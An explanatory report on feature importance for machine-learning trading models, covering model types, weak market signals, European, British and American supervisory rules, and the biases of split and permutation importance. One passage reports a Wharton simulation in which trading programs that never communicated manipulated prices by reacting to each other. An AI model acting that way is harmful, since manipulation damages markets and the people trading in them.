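# Feature importance in machine-learning trading models and its reliability for supervision

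## How a machine-learning trading model works and why it is hard to inspect

A machine-learning trading model is a program that turns market data into a forecast a firm trades on. People choose the data and the general type of formula, and a training procedure fits the details to past examples. The most accurate types produce formulas too large for anyone to read, so firms explain them indirectly by scoring how much the model relies on each input, or feature. This score is usually called feature importance. Developers use these scores to improve models, and firms also offer them as evidence that somebody understands what the model is doing.

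Machine-learning trading models are common. In 2022 the AFM, the Dutch authority for financial markets, questioned a sample of high-frequency trading firms. According to the AFM's *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, 80% to 100% of their algorithms for trading shares and futures had a machine-learning component, though the AFM warns that the sample does not represent the whole industry. The AFM's *AI in the Dutch asset management sector* (2026), a wider survey of 323 institutions, found that 53% used AI of some kind or planned to within a year. Trading by fully autonomous AI agents is still not widespread, according to the AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026). Usually, a model makes forecasts inside a system whose other parts people wrote by hand.

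### From data to order

A simple stock-ranking model will serve as a running example. Once a month it takes in four features for each of 500 stocks. Twelve-month and six-month momentum are the stock's returns over the past year and half-year. Volatility measures how widely the price has swung. The bid-ask spread is the gap between the highest price a buyer is offering and the lowest price a seller will accept, and a wide gap makes a stock expensive to trade. The model is invented, but its features are realistic. Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2018), in *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, compared thirteen models on nearly 30,000 American stocks and found that price trends, measures of trading cost and volume, and volatility ranked as the most important features across the models.

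To train the model, a developer pairs each past set of features with a label, the outcome that the model should have forecast. Here the label is the stock's return over the next 20 trading days, minus the return of a market benchmark. *When Alpha Breaks* (Sanderink, 2026) uses the same kind of label for a model that ranks up to 100 American stocks with exposure to AI. A model can also train directly on the order of the stocks, and *LambdaRankIC* (2026) compares such models with ones that forecast returns, which the user then sorts. The choice of label affects any later explanation of the model, because a feature can help to rank stocks while doing little to predict the size of their returns.

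Training adjusts the formula until its forecasts come close to the labels. A flexible formula can also match chance patterns in past data that won't recur, which is called overfitting, so developers divide the data by date. Gu and colleagues first trained their models on 1957–1974. They used 1975–1986 for validation, to choose settings such as the number of trees, and kept 1987–2016 for testing, refitting the models once a year. Only the test years count as out-of-sample, because the validation years had already influenced the choice of model. Separate test years matter because a model can do badly on new data. An ordinary linear regression on all 920 of their features, for example, had an out-of-sample R-squared of −3.46%. R-squared is the share of the variation in returns that the forecasts account for, and a negative value means that the regression did worse than forecasting zero for every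 stock in every month.

One stock, for example, has risen 30% in twelve months and 5% in six, with moderate volatility and a narrow spread. The finished model converts these four numbers into a score, which ranks the stock fourth out of 500. Fixed rules then turn this trading signal into an order. Under one rule, the firm buys the top 50 stocks and sells short the bottom 50, which means it borrows the shares and sells them to profit from a fall in price. Another rule makes the position smaller if the stock is volatile. A third subtracts what the firm already holds from the desired position to get the order.

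In 2022, the AFM found the same arrangement at firms that trade much faster. The model predicted a price, and hard-coded rules sent, changed or cancelled the orders. An explanation of the forecast therefore covers only part of how a trade is decided. If the firm sells a stock because a position has hit its limit, analysing the four features will not reveal the reason.

### Trees, forests, boosting and networks

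A decision tree sorts stocks into groups by a series of splits. The first split might separate stocks with twelve-month momentum above 10% from the rest, and the next might divide the high-momentum stocks by volatility. Each stock ends up in one final group, called a leaf, and its forecast is the average label of the training examples in that leaf. At each split, the training algorithm picks the feature and threshold that most reduce the forecast error, without considering later splits. A small tree is easy to inspect because a reader can follow a stock's path through each split.

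A random forest is a collection of such trees whose forecasts are averaged. The algorithm grows each tree on a different random resample of the training data and considers only a random subset of the features at each split. Without that restriction, the strongest feature would be used for the first split in nearly every tree, and the trees would make similar mistakes, which averaging reduces less than it reduces differing ones.

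Gradient boosting grows small trees one after another. The first tree makes a crude forecast. The algorithm fits a second tree to the errors of the first and adds a fraction of the second tree's output to the forecast. It then fits a third tree to the errors that remain and continues this way, often for hundreds of rounds. Random forests and boosted trees are both called tree ensembles.

A feed-forward neural network passes the features through layers of units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. In the networks that Gu and colleagues tested, that function leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The next layer does the same with those outputs, and the last layer adds everything into one forecast. Training changes all the weights in small steps that reduce the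 error. The best network in the study had three hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 units. With 920 features, it has about 30,000 weights. With only the four features of the stock-ranking model, the same layers would still have 833 weights.

A firm can print every threshold and weight in its model, but no single one contains the reason for a forecast. In a forest of 300 trees, a stock lands in 300 leaves, and high momentum may raise the forecast in some trees and lower it in others, depending on where the volatility splits fall. Boosting is worse in one respect, since the 200th tree describes only what the first 199 got wrong and has no meaning by itself. In a neural network, the effect of one weight depends on which later units have nonzero outputs, and that depends on the other features. Breiman (2001), who developed random forests, graded single trees A+ for interpretability and forests F, and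 called the inside of a forest a "tangled web". Ensembles are hard to interpret even when each tree is small and easy to read, as in the study by Gu and colleagues, where the trees tended to have fewer than six leaves on average.

A firm could sometimes use a readable formula instead, with some loss of predictive accuracy. In the same study, a linear regression on three well-known features had a monthly out-of-sample R-squared of 0.16%. A model that allowed each feature a curved effect, but no interactions (cases where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another), reached 0.19%. Tree ensembles and networks reached between 0.33% and 0.40%. Gu and colleagues attribute the gain to interactions, which are also what makes the formula hard to read. However, the improvement of the tree models over the linear ones was at best marginally significant.

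### What an explanation can be about

Someone who asks for an explanation of the model may want to know which features it relies on over many stocks and months, or why it produced a single output, such as ranking a stock fourth in March. Feature importance addresses the first question. An attribution answers the second by dividing one forecast among the features that went into it. The two can disagree without either being wrong. For example, twelve-month momentum may matter most across all 500 stocks, while one stock's low score is due almost entirely to an unusually wide spread.

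Explaining a model is also different from explaining the market. A high importance score for the bid-ask spread shows that the model's formula relies on the spread. It doesn't show whether investors demand higher returns for holding stocks that are hard to sell, whether the spread is merely a proxy for company size, or whether the training data contained a coincidence. Gu and colleagues write that their measurements "do not tell us about economic mechanisms". Breiman gives a reason for caution that applies even to simple formulas. Thirty variables allow about 140,000 regressions with five variables each, and many of these may fit within 1% of the best one while pointing to different variables as important. Their accuracy therefore cannot establish which variables matter in the real world.

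### Why markets are harder than most prediction tasks

The signal in markets is weak. In *Machine Learning Why Finance Is Different*, the asset manager AQR illustrates this by contrast with a person looking for cats in a thousand photographs, who will get nearly all of them right. *Deep Learning in Asset Pricing* (2019) makes the related point that machine-learning tools were built for tasks with strong signals.

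The best network of Gu and colleagues had a monthly out-of-sample R-squared of 0.40%, or 0.004. The square root of that, 0.063, is roughly the correlation between forecast and outcome. It is not exact because the study measures R-squared against a forecast of zero instead of the average return. A model whose true correlation with returns is zero would still show some correlation by luck when tested on n independent observations, typically about 1/√n (the standard error). For n = 250, about the number of trading days in a year, 1/√n is also 0.063.

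So on 250 independent observations, one of the better published models of stock returns would have a signal of only one standard error, no larger than chance ordinarily produces. Reaching two standard errors, a common minimum for taking a result seriously, takes 1,000 observations, and reaching three takes 2,250. The thousands of stocks in a market add less information than their number suggests because they rise and fall together, and each year adds only twelve months of returns.

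Forecasts with a correlation of only 0.063 with actual returns can still make money. If forecasts and returns both follow bell curves, the forecasts get the direction right about 52% of the time, and a firm that makes thousands of them can profit from that small edge. A portfolio based on the network's forecasts, with larger companies weighted more heavily, had a Sharpe ratio of 1.35, against 0.61 for the three-feature regression. (The Sharpe ratio is average return above the safe interest rate, divided by volatility.) Other usable models are similarly weak at predicting individual stocks. *Interpretable Factor Decomposition for Decision Intelligence in Large-Scale Financial Markets* (2026) presents a boosted-tree model of Chinese shares. Of the stocks in the model's top fifth, 56.4% went on to beat the median stock, compared with 50% expected from picking at random.

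Feature importance is harder to estimate than a model's overall performance because the scores divide an already small signal among the features. Suppose the four features of the stock-ranking model were uncorrelated with each other and contributed equally to an R-squared of 0.4%. Each would then have a correlation with returns of about 0.032, which is only one standard error from zero with 1,000 independent observations. A model can therefore be demonstrably profitable even when the data provide very little evidence about which of its features are responsible.

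In practice the features are related. Six-month momentum covers half of the same period as twelve-month momentum, so it is unclear how to divide credit between them. Real models have far more of this overlap. The AFM found firms using 100 to 1,000 features, many of them the same quantity measured over slightly different intervals, such as the imbalance between buy and sell orders over the last one, ten and twenty microseconds.

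Relationships in markets also change, partly because traders who find a pattern trade on it, which moves prices until the pattern fades. *Predicting Factor Decay* (2026) tests whether the returns of one investment style help to forecast those of another. The test statistic was above 60 in periods ending before 2000, which is overwhelming evidence of a link, and below 2 in periods ending after 2005, which is hardly any. *When Price Charts Rhyme* (2026) follows a model trained on price charts from before 2001. Its Sharpe ratio was 8.49 in 2001–2009 and 4.41 in 2018–2025. A version retrained on later data recovered some of the loss, with a ratio of 6.79 over 2010–2025, compared with 5.51 for the original.

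Sanderink's stock ranker shows how easily a firm could miss such a change. The average correlation between the model's ranking and the ranking of actual returns was 0.072 in 2016–2023. From 2024, during a rally in AI stocks, it fell to 0.010. Yet the simulated portfolio, which held only the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked stocks, kept making money, with a Sharpe ratio of 2.34 after trading costs. The later period lasted little more than a year, so luck may explain much of that result. A firm that watched only the profits would have had no reason to check whether the model's features still worked.

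### Who reads the explanation

Three people with different jobs may read the same importance scores. The developer, who built the model, uses them to decide which features to keep and whether a surprisingly high score points to a mistake, such as a feature that contains information from after the forecast date. A rough score is often good enough for this, because the developer can retrain the model and see what happens.

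The validator works for the same firm as the developer but independently, and decides whether to approve the model, limit its use or send it back. The supervisor works for a public authority and decides whether to accept the firm's account of its trading or press for more. The supervisor can use the validator's work as evidence. The AFM announced that it would ask some investment firms and banks for their validation reports in the third quarter of 2026, under rules that require a yearly self-assessment.

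Firms and supervisors do not fully agree on whether the inside of the model matters. Most of the trading firms that the AFM questioned in 2022 were not very concerned about explainability. They argued that an authority should judge an algorithm by the orders it sends, not by how it arrives at them, and that monitoring those orders is enough. The AFM replied that when an algorithm seems to have caused disorderly trading, the firm has to explain the algorithm's behaviour so that others can judge whether it was legitimate. The firms have a point, since harm to a market comes from orders rather than forecasts. But a record of orders shows only what the algorithm did, and a supervisor investigating a disturbance also needs to know what led to it and whether it is likely to happen again.

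## What supervisors ask of firms that trade with opaque models

European law partly supports both the trading firms and the AFM. Most of its detailed duties concern the orders an algorithm sends, which are what the firms want supervisors to examine. But a firm must also employ people who understand the algorithm and report once a year on its own checks. These rules date from 2016 and do not mention machine learning, but supervisors have since issued guidance on how they apply to trained models. The guidance is not legally binding like the rules, so a firm that departs from it may only have to answer supervisors' questions.

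### Binding law in the European Union

MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets, places general duties on firms that trade by algorithm. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU)* (2016), which became Regulation 2017/589, sets out the details. The industry calls it RTS 6, for "regulatory technical standard".

RTS 6 requires a firm's compliance staff to have "at least a general understanding" of how its trading algorithms operate and to be in continuous contact with colleagues who have detailed technical knowledge. Compliance staff also need enough authority to challenge the people running an algorithm if it causes disorderly trading or looks abusive.

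This arrangement suits handwritten rules better than trained models, because the author of a rule can usually explain why it is there. The developer of the stock-ranking model can describe the four features, the label and the number of trees, but may know no better than the compliance officer why one stock ranked fourth. RTS 6 does not settle whether knowing how a model was trained counts as knowing how it operates.

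The testing duties raise a similar difficulty. Before a firm releases or substantially updates an algorithm, it must have a testing procedure to ensure that the algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner", does not contribute to disorderly trading and keeps working in stressed markets. A person chosen by senior management must authorise the release. But training may have led the stock-ranking model to mark down volatile stocks with high momentum, which nobody intended. To test for unintended behaviour, the firm must first write down the behaviour it expects.

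Once a year, the firm's risk managers must review its algorithms, strategies and controls and write a validation report. Internal audit checks the report, senior management approves it, and the firm must correct any deficiencies. The AFM planned to collect this report from some firms in 2026, and a firm could include feature importance in it as evidence.

### How ESMA applies the law to AI

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) works to make national supervisors apply these rules consistently. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), dated 26 February, includes a section on AI. In its announcement, ESMA (2026) called the briefing a "nonbinding convergence tool", and firms do not have to explain departures from it. But ESMA encourages national authorities to use it when they inspect and authorise firms, so it will probably influence what those authorities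 ask of firms.

According to the briefing, the rules on algorithmic trading do not cover a model that only alerts a trader to an opportunity, provided that no algorithm then executes the order. The rules apply if a computer sets the price, timing or quantity of an order, even when a trader approves every order by hand. So a firm is not trading algorithmically if a portfolio manager reads the monthly stock ranking, decides how much to buy and phones a broker, but it is if fixed rules turn the ranking into a number of shares.

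Compliance staff must have a general understanding of their firm's algorithms. In its main statement about opaque models, ESMA concludes from this duty that the algorithms "should be explainable" and that firms must be able to explain adequately how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. This goes somewhat further than RTS 6 itself. A compliance officer could know what data the stock-ranking model takes in, what it forecasts and which rules produce the orders, even if no one at the firm could explain a particular ranking. A firm could reasonably argue that this is a general understanding. ESMA does not define "explainable" or "adequately", so it is hard to tell how much more it wants.

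ESMA also expects national authorities to look at how firms account for AI in their yearly self-assessments. The law firm Macfarlanes notes that neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 mentions AI. Firms are therefore legally required to carry out the assessment, but the expectation that they discuss AI in it comes from guidance.

RTS 6 requires a review before any material change and a record of who made it, who approved it and when. ESMA's briefing treats a change as material if it may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. Its list of changes after which a firm should consider testing again includes "retraining or modifying machine learning components". Retraining is routine, and while Gu and colleagues retrained their models once a year, a trading firm may do so much more often. Retraining can change a model's thresholds and weights, and therefore its forecasts, even when the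 program code stays the same.

ESMA also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material, untested change. Suppose each monthly retraining changes one of the 50 stocks that the stock-ranking model would buy given the same data. Each change is small, but after a year as many as 12 of the 50 stocks could be different. A validator who compares each version only with the previous one would miss this, so they should also compare it with the version the firm last approved.

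The EU's AI Act adds little for most trading models. It prohibits some AI systems and imposes strict duties on those it classes as high-risk, including an assessment before they go on the market. ESMA confirms that algorithmic trading is not currently classed as high-risk, although the list is reviewed every year. A trading system that deals directly with the public may have to disclose that it is AI. The stock-ranking model doesn't deal with the public, so the pressure on a European firm to explain the model comes from RTS 6 and ESMA's interpretation of those rules.

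### What the FCA found at ten trading firms

Britain kept RTS 6 when it left the EU. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises conduct in British markets, examined how ten firms that trade with their own money were complying with it. For the *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), FCA staff read each firm's latest self-assessment and validation report, requested data and held meetings. The review creates no new requirements, but it gives a rare view of how firms carry out these duties.

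Compliance staff at some firms had strong technical knowledge and challenged developers about how an algorithm would behave in the market. At other firms they knew less, and the FCA concluded that this limited their ability to challenge trading behaviour. A feature importance report would be of little use to the second group, who would have to trust the developer's interpretation.

Many firms kept a detailed inventory of their algorithms that described in words what each one was supposed to do. A validator can compare a trained model with its description. If the inventory describes the stock-ranking model as a momentum strategy, but the importance scores show that it relies mainly on the bid-ask spread, either the description or the model needs attention.

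Most firms had also defined what counts as a material change, and some searched for changes that staff had wrongly classed as minor. Testing was less consistent across firms. Firms tested their algorithms on invented scenarios, past periods of market stress, or both, but some firms' tests were unsophisticated or covered too few conditions. Some focused on whether the algorithm worked and relied mostly on post-trade checks for the risk of market abuse. Firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the vendor's simulations, and some did not understand well how the vendor had developed the product.

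The review does not cover machine learning or how to explain a model. The FCA has since published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice with AI across the financial industry, drawn from its supervision and from schemes in which firms test AI with its support.

### Model risk guidance for banks

Banks that trade also have to consider guidance on model risk, the danger of losing money through decisions based on a model's output. The current US guidance is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which it issued with two other banking agencies on 17 April 2026. It replaced SR 11-7, which dated from 2011. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It does not cover hedge funds or independent trading firms, which are not banks.

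Validation under SR 26-2 includes checking a model's conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design, assumptions and choice of data make sense. This is separate from checking whether its forecasts came true. For some models, a validator can examine the underlying theory, as with an option-pricing formula derived from stated assumptions about how prices move. A boosted-tree model has no such derivation, and the Federal Reserve accepts that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical in such cases.

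Feature importance could count as an interpretability measure, so SR 26-2 gives American banks a fairly clear reason to produce it. But the guidance doesn't define interpretability measures or set a standard for them. Banks can also use benchmarking instead, so a bank could compare its stock-ranking model with a simple regression and produce no importance scores.

SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI, which produces text or other content, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave banks to choose suitable controls. The guidance covers other kinds of AI, so it would apply to the stock-ranking model. It would not apply to a trading agent built on a language model, even though the agent is probably harder to explain.

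The guidance, SR 26-2, is also not enforceable. The agencies state that they will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, but they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to "unsafe or unsound practices". A bank that cannot explain a profitable model therefore faces little risk from SR 26-2 alone, but it may be in a weaker position after a large loss.

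British banks follow principles that the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, issued in May 2023. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) compares them with similar documents from other countries. The PRA describes explainability as how well people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. It considers a model more complex if it lacks explainability, and complexity is one reason to examine a model more closely.

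The Bank of England and the PRA emphasised in a letter to the government that the principles apply to any technology, according to RegAlert's summary, *The Bank and PRA Response to HMT, DSIT and DBT on AI* (2026). Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) reports that banks and insurers at PRA meetings in late 2025 saw no immediate need for rules specific to AI. In separate meetings, chief risk officers discussed how to put the existing principles into practice, including on explainability.

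Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published the final version of its guideline E-23 on model risk in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. The 2023 draft was unusually direct about explanation. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that in it the supervisor expected validation to ensure that the relevant people could understand the model.

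### Five limitations of explanation techniques

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues wrote their review for the Financial Stability Institute, a body at the Bank for International Settlements that helps supervisors develop their methods. They examined six documents from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States, including the American guidance that SR 26-2 later replaced. Only a couple mentioned explainability explicitly. The others implied it, for instance through the expectation that senior managers understand a model well enough to challenge it.

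Supervisors want closer checks on riskier models, and an opaque model used for important decisions is likely to get a high risk rating. They therefore demand the most understanding of models that are hard to understand. The guidelines differ on what a firm should do when it cannot meet this demand. For models bought from outside, Japan's supervisor accepts validation based on the best available information, while the Emirati central bank does not allow a firm to treat such a model as fit for purpose unless the firm fully understands it.

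Firms usually try to close the gap with techniques applied to the finished model, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list five limitations of these:

1. Inaccuracy. The explanation may not match what the model did. A report might credit momentum for a high ranking that really came from low volatility.
2. Instability. A small change in the data can produce a very different explanation.
3. Failure to generalise. An explanation that holds for one set of data, such as large companies in calm years, may not hold for a wider one.
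4. No ground truth. There is no generally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete.
5. Misleading interpretations. A false explanation can look plausible, and a developer can manipulate a model so that it produces one.

The fourth limitation makes the others harder to deal with. A firm can check a forecast by waiting 20 trading days to see what the stock does, but nothing that happens later will show how much of the forecast was due to momentum. An inaccurate explanation can therefore remain in the file for years.

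The authors present these limitations as warnings and do not estimate how often the problems occur. They support each limitation with one earlier study, and none of these studies is about trading. They regard explainability as a matter of degree and suggest that firms use several techniques together. They also propose letting firms use some opaque models that clearly outperform simple ones, if there are enough safeguards.

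The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run with the FCA, had 118 respondents. Of the firms using AI, 81% used some method to explain it. Feature importance was the most popular, at 72%, followed by SHAP, which divides a model's output among its features, at 64%. More than half of the firms used three or more methods. Gradient boosting was the most common type of model, with 32% of reported uses.

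These figures describe the financial industry as a whole and may not fit trading firms. Banks and insurers made up 87 of the 118 respondents, and many of their models detect fraud or improve internal processes. Firms could also have a technique without fully understanding their models. Among firms that used AI or planned to, 46% reported only a partial understanding of their AI technologies and 34% reported a complete one. The Bank of England attributes the lack of full understanding largely to models bought from outside.

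The Bank of England and the FCA published a new edition of their survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), in October 2026. About 100 firms completed it, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood these systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on assurances from the supplier. A firm in that position may be unable to compute importance scores itself, because most methods require it at least to run the model repeatedly on altered data.

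### Five questions for a trading model

Taken together, the rules and guidance give a supervisor five questions to ask about a model.

*Which inputs does the model use?* Compliance staff can hardly have a general understanding of an algorithm without knowing this. A list of features only partly answers the question, because the stock-ranking model takes in four features but might rely almost entirely on one. Of the five questions, importance scores address this one most directly.

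*Is there a sound economic reason for its forecasts?* This question comes mainly from the bank guidance on conceptual soundness. RTS 6 covers how algorithms behave and how firms control them, so a firm can comply with it while trading on a pattern that nobody can explain. A validator still has good reason to ask, because an unexplained pattern is more likely to be a coincidence. Importance scores can show which feature needs an economic explanation, but they can't show why that feature would help predict the market.

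Supervisors ask whether the model has changed since it was approved. A firm can answer part of this from its records of who changed what and when. If it retrains the model every month, it also needs to compare how the new and approved versions behave. A shift in the importance scores may reveal a change that is not visible in the program code, provided that the scores do not also shift by chance.

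Supervisors ask how a model will behave in new conditions. RTS 6 requires algorithms to keep working in stressed markets, and the FCA looked at the simulations that firms use to test this. An importance score calculated on past data describes how the model behaved on those data. If the bid-ask spread hardly varied in that period, its score may be close to zero even though the model would react strongly if the spread suddenly widened.

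Supervisors ask whether a model's orders could disrupt or manipulate the market. Firms have to test for disorderly trading before release, monitor for it in real time and run automated surveillance for manipulation. They also need pre-trade controls, which block orders that are too large or too far from the market price. The model's forecast is only one influence on the orders, and some harm arises from interactions between firms. 凤凰网 describes a simulation from the Wharton School in which trading programs that never communicated could still manipulate prices by reacting to one another. Examining one program's features would probably not reveal this.

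RTS 6, ESMA's briefing, the FCA's review and SR 26-2 do not name a method for explaining a model or set a pass mark for an explanation. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report neither in the guidelines they compared. The closest example in their review is a paper for insurance supervisors, which suggests that insurers could use complex AI if they also use tools "such as Shapley values or LIME", but names these tools only as examples. SHAP is based on Shapley values, and LIME fits a simple model around a single forecast.

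RTS 6 requires a firm's systems to handle twice the highest number of messages of the past six months and to produce real-time alerts within five seconds. A supervisor can check both requirements with a log file. The rules set no such standard for explanations, so each firm chooses its own method and decides what result is good enough. If one method ranks twelve-month momentum first and another ranks the bid-ask spread first, a supervisor has no rule for deciding which to believe.

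## Scoring features by tree splits and by shuffling

Methods disagree partly because importance has several definitions. To score the importance of twelve-month momentum, one validator might add up how much splits on it improved the trees during training. Another might shuffle the momentum column and measure how much worse the forecasts become. A third might train a new model without momentum, and a fourth might train one on momentum alone.

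### Split importance

Suppose the stock-ranking model only has to forecast whether a stock will go up or down against the benchmark. A tree starts with 100 training cases, 50 up and 50 down. Gini impurity measures how mixed a group is, and equals one minus the sum of the squared proportions of each outcome. Here it is 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5, the highest possible value for two outcomes. A group with only one outcome has an impurity of zero.

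The algorithm then splits the cases by twelve-month momentum. The 60 cases with high momentum contain 40 up and 20 down, with an impurity of 0.444. The other 40 contain 10 up and 30 down, with an impurity of 0.375. Weighted by group size, the new impurity is 0.6 × 0.444 + 0.4 × 0.375 = 0.417. The split lowers impurity by 0.083, and the algorithm credits this reduction to momentum.

Splits further down the tree earn less because they sort fewer cases. Suppose volatility divides the group of 40 into 20 cases that all went down and 20 with 10 up and 10 down. Impurity within the group falls from 0.375 to 0.25. That is a larger drop than the first split achieved, but it applies to only 40 of the 100 cases, so volatility gets 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.05. For a whole ensemble, the formula is:

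split importance of a feature = average over trees of the sum, over all splits on that feature, of (cases at the split ÷ all cases) × (fall in impurity)

When the label is a return instead of a direction, the variance of the labels replaces Gini impurity. The score takes almost no extra computation, because the algorithm has already calculated every fall in impurity while choosing the splits. Some software instead counts how often the trees split on each feature, which gives a split near the bottom of a tree as much weight as the first one.

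### Why useless features get positive scores

Because the algorithm always keeps the best split it finds, a feature with many possible splits has more chances to be chosen by luck. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) showed this in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* by simulating 1,000 datasets, each with 120 cases, a coin flip as the outcome and five features that contained no information about it. One feature was continuous, and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 unordered categories. Split importance should have been about equal for all five, but it strongly favoured the continuous feature and the ones with many categories. A feature with two categories allows only one split, while four categories allow seven and 20 allow more than 500,000.

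The researchers then made the two-category feature informative, with a positive outcome 30% of the time in one category and 70% in the other, but split importance still failed to pick it out.

The four features of the stock-ranking model are all numbers, but they can also differ in how many distinct values they take. Volatility has a different value for almost every stock, while a spread quoted in whole cents might take only a dozen. A yes-or-no feature, such as whether the company pays a dividend, would be at a greater disadvantage than the spread.

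Useless features also score above zero because a split never raises impurity on the data used to choose it, so each split on a useless feature can only add to its score. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, describe an extreme case in which every feature is noise and the trees keep splitting until each leaf contains a single case. The scores then add up to the entire variance of the labels, as if the features explained all of it.

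Li and colleagues also proved that the expected total score of the noise features is at most a constant times d × log(np) ÷ m, where n is the number of cases, p the number of features, d the maximum depth of the trees and m the minimum number of cases in a leaf. Deep trees with small leaves are therefore the most prone to giving noise features high scores, and small boosted trees like those of Gu and colleagues should be less prone to it than a deep random forest. The proof assumes that cases are independent, but stocks in the same market are not.

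Several corrections exist. Strobl and colleagues recommend a different type of forest that chooses each split's feature with a statistical test that accounts for the number of categories. It also draws each tree's training cases without replacement, because the duplicates in an ordinary resample exaggerate chance patterns. Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, add a shuffled copy of every feature to compete for splits, then subtract the copy's score from the original's. Because the copy has the same number of distinct values, the subtraction removes the unfair advantage of features with many values, and useless features average zero. The calculation is almost as fast as ordinary split importance.

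Both methods grow a new forest, so the scores do not describe the model that the firm trades with. Li and colleagues avoid this by rescoring the existing trees. A random forest typically grows each tree on about 63% of the training cases, and their method uses the rest to check whether each feature's splits bring the forecast closer to the label. In their tests on simulated and genomic data, the method often separated relevant features from noise better than other widely used scores did.

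Without such a check, split importance cannot show that a feature forecasts anything. The training algorithm chose the splits to fit past returns, and the score measures how well they fit those same returns. If the trees used volatility to memorise which stocks happened to do well in 2015, the resulting improvement in fit counts fully towards volatility's score. In *Rethinking Variable Importance in Machine Learning*, Jo and Kim studied portfolios that machine-learning models built from company characteristics and found that importance measured on the training data gave little reliable guidance.

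### Permutation importance

Permutation importance can use data from after the training period. The developer runs the finished model on the test data and records its average loss, a measure of error. The developer then shuffles the bid-ask spread column, so that each stock gets another stock's spread but keeps its other three features, and runs the model again.

permutation importance of a feature = average loss with the feature shuffled − average loss with the true data

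If shuffling the spread lowers the model's out-of-sample R-squared from 0.40% to 0.31%, the spread has an importance of 0.09 percentage points. This method works for any model the firm can run, including a neural network or a vendor's product whose code is secret.

*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) shows that in a linear regression with squared-error loss, a feature with coefficient b has an expected permutation importance on the training data of 2b² times the feature's variance. The score therefore depends both on how strongly the model's prediction responds to the feature and on how much the feature varied in that data.

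The choice of loss can change the ranking of features. *Leveraging Continuous Trade Data for Intraday Imbalance Price Forecasting* (2026) studies models that forecast a range of possible electricity prices. It calculates importance separately for each part of the range, using a loss that penalises forecasts differently for being too high and too low. A feature can then matter for extreme prices and hardly at all for typical ones. In the stock-ranking model, squared error is sensitive to the size of returns, while a rank correlation depends only on the order of the stocks. Neither quite fits a firm that trades only the top 50 and the bottom 50, because a feature that only helps sort the 400 stocks in the middle would be scored as important without affecting any trades. A report should therefore name the loss and explain how it relates to how the firm uses the forecasts.

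Shuffling is random, so two runs give different scores. Strobl and colleagues advise repeating the analysis with several random seeds before interpreting the results. *Performance of models for monitoring sustainable development goals from remote sensing* (2026), which had only 86 cases, shuffled each feature 200 times in each of five test sets. It reported importance as the error after shuffling divided by the original error. Only one feature had a ratio above 1 in at least 97.5% of the results.

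Repeated shuffling reduces only the randomness that comes from the shuffling itself. If the test period is a single year in which expensive-to-trade stocks happened to do well, 10,000 shuffles will give a very precise score for that year but a poor guide to the next. Scores can be negative when the model happens to do better with scrambled data. An example in pymlfinance's *Feature Importance*, a guide to open-source trading software, uses artificial data with three informative features. One of them scored −0.008, below all five noise features. Two other features partly duplicated the informative ones, which may have contributed to the low score.

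Permutation importance does not systematically favour useless features with many values. In simulations by Strobl and colleagues, the scores of such features averaged about zero, although they varied more from run to run. The method was much less reliable when signals were weak. When the informative feature shifted the probability of an outcome from 30% to 70%, an ordinary random forest gave it the highest permutation score in 93% of runs. When the shift was from 45% to 55%, it did so in 19% of runs, about the same as the 20% expected from choosing one of the five features at random. By market standards, 45% to 55% is a strong signal, since even 52% accuracy can be profitable. The simulations used 120 cases, and trading firms have far more, though theirs are not independent.

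Split and permutation importance can also disagree when the signal is strong. *Signature-based identification of volatility models from path geometry* (2026) used boosted trees to identify which mathematical model had generated a series of volatility values. One feature ranked second by permutation, with about 12% of the total importance, but much lower in the software's built-in ranking.

### Forecasts for combinations that never occur

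Suppose a stock has fallen 60% in twelve months, and the shuffle gives it another stock's six-month momentum of +200%. Both numbers could be true only if the price had dropped by 87% and then tripled. The training data probably contain nothing like this, but the model produces a forecast anyway, and any error in that forecast counts towards the importance of six-month momentum.

Hooker and Mentch, later joined by Zhou, argue that this makes the method misleading when features are related. For example, if a model includes both sex and pregnancy, shuffling either one would make it forecast for pregnant men. To measure the effect, they simulated an outcome as a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Five features had the same weight, so they should have tied in importance. When two of them had a correlation of 0.9, shuffling ranked those two above the other three in random forests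 and neural networks, and often above a feature with a weight 20% larger. In linear regressions, it ranked the features correctly.

A simpler simulation shows why. The outcome depended on only one feature, but a second feature was strongly correlated with it. The random forest learned the right pattern where it had data, but it had no cases near combinations of a high value of one feature and a low value of the other. For those combinations, each tree based its forecast on cases from one end of the data or the other, depending on which feature it had split on. Shuffling the irrelevant feature moved many cases into this empty area, which changed their forecasts and made the feature look important.

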